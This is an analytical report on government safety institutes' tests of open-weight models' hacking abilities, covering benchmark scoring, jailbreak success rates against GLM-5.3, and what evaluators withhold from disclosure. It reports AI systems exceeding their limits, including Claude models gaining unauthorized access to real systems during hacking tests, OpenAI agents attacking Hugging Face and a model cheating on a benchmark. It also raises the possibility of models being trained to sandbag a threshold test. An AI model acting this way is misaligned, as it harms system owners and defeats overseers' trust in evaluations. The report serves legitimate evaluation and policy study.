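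Most of the comparable scores come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, the model gets a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, that has a known flaw. It also gets the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to write code that exploits it. According to CAISI, each task has 16 "flags", which start with reaching the faulty code and making it crash. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of flags captured, so a model can score 32% without completing any attack.

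### What the Kimi K3 notice contains

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, so the two bodies apparently tested a hosted version. They ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". A later tester who downloads the weights may therefore not be repeating quite the same test.

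On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its other nine must have averaged about step 15.

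| Fact about the test | The Last Ones | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | Absent |
| Limit on each attempt | 100 million tokens | Absent |
| Scaffold | Absent | Absent |
| Uncertainty | Absent from the text | 95% confidence intervals on the chart |
| Safeguards | System-level safeguards off for closed American models; Kimi K3's did not stop its attempts | The same |

The institutes refer readers to "prior published reports" for the method behind their combined scale of hacking ability, but don't name one. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, from two weeks earlier, describes the scaffold for ExploitBench and a limit of 300 messages per task. The same settings may have applied to Kimi K3, but the institutes don't confirm it. They updated the notice on 12 August without listing the changes.

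The joint notice is on NIST's website, and UK AISI doesn't seem to have published its own version. The two institutes don't state who ran which test. They probably divided the work, as they had for their 2024 joint reports, since ExploitBench appears in CAISI's earlier report and The Last Ones belongs to UK AISI. GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps appeared in an earlier UK AISI post.

### One success in ten, six in ten and none in 41

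The institutes note that the most capable closed models had solved The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, each model's true success rate could fall within a wide range.

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 10 attempts | 2% to 40% |
| 6 successes in 10 attempts | 31% to 83% |
| 7 successes in 10 attempts | 40% to 89% |
| 0 successes on 41 tasks | 0% to 9% |

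A single success proves that Kimi K3 can complete this attack, but it's poor evidence of how often it would succeed. An attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 17% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were at the bottom of the interval, and about a 99% chance if it were at the top. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems, which goes a little further than the result because all ten attempts were on one network. They do list the ways in which this network differs from a real one, including that it has no active defenders and was built with an intended route for the attacker.

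The evidence that other models are more reliable is moderately strong. If two models were equally able, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 and 6 about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 1 and 7 about 2% of the time. The average number of steps adds to the evidence because it also counts progress in failed attempts. It can't be read as a percentage of skill, though, because the steps differ in difficulty and a model may get stuck at the same one every time.

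Kimi K3 produced no complete exploit in 41 tasks, but this doesn't prove that it can't write one. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the model might still succeed on as many as 9% of similar tasks. All 41 also concern the same piece of software, and the institutes don't state how many attempts the model made at each task.

### Six sets of ExploitBench scores

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to NIST. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. Four sources have published ExploitBench scores for one or both models, some more than once. The table converts the Japanese institute's scores, and the CAISI score it quotes, from points out of 16.

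| Source | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | How the testers counted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One attempt per task |
| Japanese institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt per task |
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | No score | Absent |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | No score | Absent |
| CAISI, September | No score | About 61% | Best of three |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | For GLM-5.3, every flag captured in any of three attempts |

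The Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 is the clearest warning in the table. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the new model scored 3.8%, far below its predecessor. The institute examined the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it may have written working exploits without submitting them.

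The institute then changed three settings in its scaffold at once. Two controlled whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the third added an explicit instruction to use its reasoning mode. Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose to 52.1%. The institute couldn't determine how much each change had contributed. Another team with the same weights and tasks and a limit of 300 exchanges could get either score, depending on settings that many reports would omit.

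GLM-5.2's original score of 17.5% had looked plausible. The institute published it on 2 October and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. When the institute retested GLM-5.2 with the new settings, the score rose to 21.0%. Some of that increase may be luck, but the old settings may also have lowered the original score without anyone noticing.

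The institute compared both models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 32.6% in the earlier round. It didn't retest Opus 4.8 with the revised settings. CAISI measured 38.1% for the same model with the developer's system-level safeguards off. GLM-5.3 would still be well ahead of Opus 4.8 with either score, but the size of its lead depends on which one is used.

The Japanese comparison between the two GLM models is much firmer. Under the revised settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest stage on 8 of the 41 tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. Seven of those eight were cases of arbitrary code execution. If the two models were equally able, there would be less than a 1% chance of all eight differences favoring the same model.

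### Which gaps have an explanation

CAISI's score of about 61% is 9 points above the Japanese institute's, probably partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts. Working out how many points that added requires the result of each attempt.

The same rule can't explain why CAISI's score is also about 7 points above Z.ai's. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes combining the flags from different attempts, which gives a score at least as high as counting only the best attempt. If a model captures flags 1 to 8 on its first attempt and flags 1 to 6 and 9 on its second, the better attempt has eight flags, but Z.ai would count nine. If CAISI counted only the best attempt, as the Japanese institute's account indicates, its score should have been lower than Z.ai's.

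The scaffold is the most likely cause. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without web tools and with a maximum of 300 rounds. For GLM-5.2, CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect and turned on AutoNudge, which presumably prompts a model to continue when it stops. Such a prompt could make a large difference for a model that sometimes fails to submit its work. But this is a guess about GLM-5.3, and chance or hosting could also have contributed.

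Z.ai's 54.4% and the Japanese institute's 52.1% are close partly because the two testers counted differently, so the match is weaker evidence of a successful replication than it appears. If the Japanese institute had made three attempts and combined the flags, its score would almost certainly have risen, perhaps past Z.ai's.

The scores of 21.4% and 24% for GLM-5.2 are harder to explain because CAISI was involved in both, two weeks apart. CAISI's report gives margins of error of ±0.9 for GLM-5.2 and ±1.1 for the three other models. These are exactly the standard errors that the simple formula for a percentage gives for 1,968 independent results (41 tasks × 16 flags × 3 attempts), so CAISI probably averaged three attempts. If the joint notice combined the same attempts under a best-of-three rule, the score would have risen without any new test.

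Those margins are also too small for a claim about exploits in general, because flags on the same task are related. If a model captured either every flag on a task or none, with the same outcome each time, the standard error for GLM-5.2 would be 6.4 points instead of 0.9. The right standard error for similar tasks is between those two figures.

Z.ai's figures of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3 round to the scores in the joint notice. This may not be independent confirmation, because Z.ai describes its ExploitBench settings only for GLM-5.3 and may have taken the other scores from someone else's tests.

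Another institute could resolve much of this for about $2,000 by running GLM-5.3 through the 41 tasks three times and publishing the flags from every attempt. Readers could then calculate the average, the best of three and the combined score. The Japanese institute estimated that one pass cost $679, and the logged running time was about 74 hours.

The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, but its result doesn't belong in the table. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios (23%) at least once. The scenarios come from Irregular's own CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with several dependent stages. The 23% figure doesn't mean that Irregular found the model less than half as capable as Z.ai did.

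In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. The Japanese institute raised a similar concern about ExploitBench, because its flaws are public, as are some analyses and exploits of them. Memorization could make a new model look stronger than an older one that saw less of this material in training, which would affect estimates of how quickly open models are catching up. It can't explain why two testers got different scores from identical weights.

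### How many months behind

Governments want to know how far open models trail closed ones because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. It put the gap at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from January to September 2025. CAISI has made similar comparisons with other benchmarks.

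| Basis of the comparison | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by the developer | About 2 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) | No estimate |
| UK AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| CAISI, hacking benchmarks | No estimate | About 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |
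| CAISI, all subjects | About 8 months (GPT-5) | About 6 months (GPT-5.2) |

The two institutes used different tasks to test GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and both placed it level with Opus 4.6, UK AISI on its short tasks and CAISI on its combined scale. This is more reassuring than two matching percentages would be, because both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with the same closed models. The agreement can hold even if an institute's scaffold lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but it won't hold if the scaffold suits some models better than others, as the Japanese test shows.

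Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading models range from two months to more than seven. UK AISI's headline range is 4 to 7 months, but its result on The Last Ones, a test network, suggests a slightly larger gap. The model did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best hacking model of its time. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls on the network because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

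The difference between two and eight months comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, which is a good reason to trust it over a developer's selection. But CAISI weighted subjects equally, so one test of abstract reasoning counted as much as three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on the reasoning test, against 63% for Opus 4.6, yet beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. More weight on mathematics would have shortened the gap.

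CAISI's estimates of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 don't establish that the gap is closing, because the two evaluations used different benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 results include no abstract reasoning test and add ExploitBench. Establishing a trend would require both models' scores on the same benchmarks. CAISI (2026) also published a short web summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, which keeps the comparisons with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but directs readers to the full report for the benchmarks behind them.

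Even the institutes' token limits are in different units. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens on its hacking challenges:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so its total input can be very large. Suppose it writes 100,000 tokens, receives 500,000 tokens of new material and reads 20 million tokens in all. CAISI's weighted total would be 100,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 615,000, well within its limit. If UK AISI counts every token equally, its limit would have ended the attempt long before that point. UK AISI confirmed that the matching closed models stayed the same with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, so the token limit probably didn't determine its result.

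The cost of the same number of tokens also varies between models. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. A gap measured at equal cost could therefore be much shorter, although UK AISI's results don't establish DeepSeek's actual chance of success per attempt.

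All these estimates describe the past. Defenders would rather know how soon open models will match today's best closed ones, but UK AISI cautioned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 came out four months after that jump. In an Anthropic post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". CAISI's ExploitBench scores, about 61% for GLM-5.3 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, seem to support this. But GLM-5.3's score is a best of three and Mythos Preview's appears to be an average, so Mythos Preview might well be ahead if both were scored the same way.

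Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. That is longer than the four months since Mythos Preview, but both estimates can be right, because a model can catch up at writing exploits for a browser engine and still lag on other kinds of hacking.

An attacker's choice of model also depends on safeguards, which most of these comparisons remove. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks with its safeguards on, and it never refused. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. If the finding holds, an open model could be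 more useful to a criminal than a closed model that is months ahead in ability.

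## What institutes withhold, and why

Institutes leave some facts out of their reports on purpose. In February 2026 the Network still listed what evaluators should and should not share among its open questions. According to AISI, disclosing methods can help others reproduce a dangerous ability, though this is less of a problem with public benchmarks. The Canadian institute has since given its own answer in the post on ISED's website. It favors openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous test content, attack methods, and questions that could end up in training data. Companies and governments also cite commercial confidentiality and national security as reasons to withhold information, neither of which the Canadian post lists.

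### Reasons for keeping a test closed

To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators may write detailed questions about weapons and pair each with a correct answer. Because the finished dataset could help a criminal, ISED would share it only with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Other readers should still learn how the evaluators made and validated the dataset, and might see synthetic examples, which are invented items that resemble the real ones. For the hacking test in the earlier example, an institute could write that four security specialists built the 100 tasks, that two others solved each task to check it, and that 30 tasks involve web servers. It could also include one invented task.

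Publishing a full account of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards) would likewise let attackers repeat it. Readers may be able to work out the technique even from a vague description, so the Canadian institute wants evaluators to consider what a report implies as well as what it states.

Developers may also train later models on published test questions, deliberately or not, and the test then measures memory. The Canadian institute suggests keeping part of every dataset private and using it as a control. Suppose an institute picks 40 of its 100 hacking tasks at random and publishes them. If a later model solves 32 of those 40 (80%) but only 33 of the 60 private ones (55%), the gap is 25 points, give or take 18, which is good evidence that the published tasks leaked into the model's training data. The institute would have to hold back a large share, because developers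 can use even a few published questions to generate similar ones for training. However, outsiders can't check the quality of tasks that stay private.

Evaluators can judge these three dangers themselves, but the developer decides which commercial information is sensitive, and it may benefit from hiding a bad result. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Still, developers have real secrets, such as unreleased models, and an institute that depends on their consent will lose access if it reveals them.

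A government may want to hide which threats it is testing for, or the score at which it would act. If a developer knew that a score of 60% on a secret hacking test would trigger a review, and its model scored 62%, it could train the model to fail a few tasks.

### Three audiences

ISED proposes different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies and for developers. The right-hand column applies its advice to the hacking test.

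| Audience | What the Canadian institute would show | What that could mean for the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand and assess the result, but nothing that would help an attacker | The score, the settings, and how the evaluators built and checked the tasks |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments, evaluation networks and independent overseers | More sensitive information, under suitable controls | The tasks, the transcripts and the jailbreaks |
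| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | The exact prompts that got past its model's safeguards |

The post leaves the controls to the institutes. A trusted body would need to know whether it may copy the files, show them to its own ministers, or use the tasks on another company's model. Sharing test content with developers is awkward because a company that receives the private tasks to fix a weakness could also train on them. An institute could avoid this by sending only the transcripts that show the weakness.

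### Can ordinary settings cause harm?

Most facts that readers need for a comparison describe the evaluators' work rather than anything dangerous. The table gives the most plausible objection to publishing each fact and a way around it.

| Fact | Possible harm | What an institute could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Reveals an unreleased model or its launch date | A code name and the date of testing, then the product name at launch |
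| Token budget | Shows attackers how long to keep trying | The budget |
| Number of attempts and scoring rule | Hardly any | Both |
| Grader's error rate | Hardly any, though examples of its mistakes could show developers how to fool it | Separate rates for wrong passes and wrong failures |
| Safeguards | News of a successful jailbreak tells attackers that one exists | Which safeguards were on; the jailbreak goes only to the developer and trusted bodies |
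| Scaffold | A very good hacking scaffold is itself a hacking tool | A list of its tools and the time spent on it, without the code |
| Result for each item | Task names may reveal dangerous subjects | Passes and failures under arbitrary item numbers |

The objection to publishing the token budget is weak. An attacker might learn from the budget that 50 million tokens work where 10 million fail, but could find that out by running the model for longer. Defenders need the same figure to judge how expensive an attack would be.

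Developers have a better argument when a model is unreleased, because rivals can combine several harmless facts to work out a secret. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy gives medians of 73.1 million tokens, $168 and 15.4 hours for a run of GPT-6.2 Astra. Dividing the cost and the token count by the tokens and the time, respectively, gives a price of roughly $2.30 per million tokens and a speed of about 1,300 tokens a second, including tokens the model read. This reveals little about a model already on sale. But if an institute published the same three figures for a model months before its launch, rivals could estimate its price and speed and adjust their own plans.

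This is a good reason to delay publishing some figures, but not to withhold them forever. It also doesn't apply to the number of attempts or the grader's error rate, which reveal nothing about how the model works. Developers themselves sometimes publish results for models they haven't released. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses two internal models in Anthropic's August 2026 report, one of them known only as "Model 2", with test scores alongside those of named models. An institute could also use such a label and link it to the product's name after launch.

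If an institute withholds information from a field, it can write "withheld until release" or "withheld for security" instead of leaving the field blank. Readers would then know that the institute had recorded the information, and they could ask for it later.

### The secret American framework

Governments can keep a test's content secret without hiding the rules for running it. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark in the White House's framework for reviewing new models, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works."

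The administration has kept secret both the framework and the benchmarking process that decides which models it covers. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 allows officials to classify the process and gives the decision on each model to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Fortune (2026). In August, officials told companies that the administration would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. This left others to guess what the framework contains, including researchers and American allies, several of which have institutes in the Network.

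The secrecy could also affect published test results. The framework is supposed to set requirements for confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). These requirements may limit what CAISI can publish about an unreleased model. If a future CAISI report omits the model version, readers won't know whether that was CAISI's choice, the developer's demand or a requirement of the framework.

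Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter of 30 October, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. The government withheld all of them in full and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

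The government has a stronger case for withholding some records than others. Twenty-eight of them, totaling 46 pages, are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists. Companies have reason to protect those lists, and foreign spies would want to know who already has an unreleased model.

The government justifies withholding the seven-page framework by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption that covers internal deliberations and legal advice. Parts of the framework may well be sensitive, especially if they describe thresholds. But it seems unlikely that every sentence is sensitive, because the document explains how private companies take part in a voluntary program. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents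 it reviewed.

Secrecy about procedure may also weaken the program. Semafor reported industry fears that companies that had not been briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. According to The Daily Signal, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. The second defense is weak, since NIST publishes drafts of its testing guidance and revises them in public.

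### Who may block or edit a report

An evaluator's agreement with a developer determines what it can publish. The best documented terms are those of METR, an independent evaluation group that now opens its reports with a statement about redactions. METR is not a government body, and institutes may have negotiated different terms, but METR's agreements show what developers have been willing to accept.

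METR disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions and made only minor changes after the company's comments. The terms had improved by November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

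The right to disclose redactions matters because a company can block a report without readers knowing. Suppose a company allows seven of ten reviews and blocks the three most critical. The evaluators who wrote the other seven can truthfully state that the company removed nothing, but readers will still get too favorable a picture. The Canadian institute already asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and a sentence on who could block or edit the report would fit in that disclosure.

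Publication rights also matter when a developer includes an institute's findings in its own system card, as OpenAI did with UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. If the institute can't publish its own account, the company could publish the results with safeguards on and omit those with safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such selective reporting understates how dangerous a model would be once someone found a jailbreak.

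### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgment

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR had access to the internal version. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

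Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. This matters for the next model, because monitoring that keeps the risk low now might also be enough for a somewhat more capable model, but if the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, that protection shrinks as they improve.

This is one fairly light review of one company's document, and METR based the review entirely on the internal report. It shows that a company can leave out evidence that matters without making its headline conclusion wrong, but it can't show how often withheld material would change a reader's view of an institute's test.

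### Remedies that evaluators have tried

METR tried tiered reporting for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers get much more reassurance from that statement than they would from a report that omitted information without saying so.

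For sensitive details, STREAM recommends another remedy: having a body with full access vouch for what the public version leaves out. METR has done similar work for Anthropic since at least October 2025. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's reviewers compared redacted and unredacted drafts and tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced them. METR (2026) also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

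In one such check in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the company's report alone. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

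Readers still have to trust the checker, which may depend on the company for access to the company's next model. Institutes could reduce this problem by checking each other's redactions, because neither institute would be the other's client. They would first need the developer's permission to share its confidential material with each other.

The Network's members have already shared logs in their joint exercises, and in the 2024 pilot they found the error in Singapore's score by doing so. But those exercises used open-weight models. Logs from an unreleased model may reveal how it reasons, so its developer would have stronger grounds to object to sharing them.

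Developers' exchanges with METR suggest that sharing logs is worth the effort. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

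Partial logs can mislead recipients. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An institute that receives another's logs should therefore ask for a count of all attempts, including any with missing transcripts.
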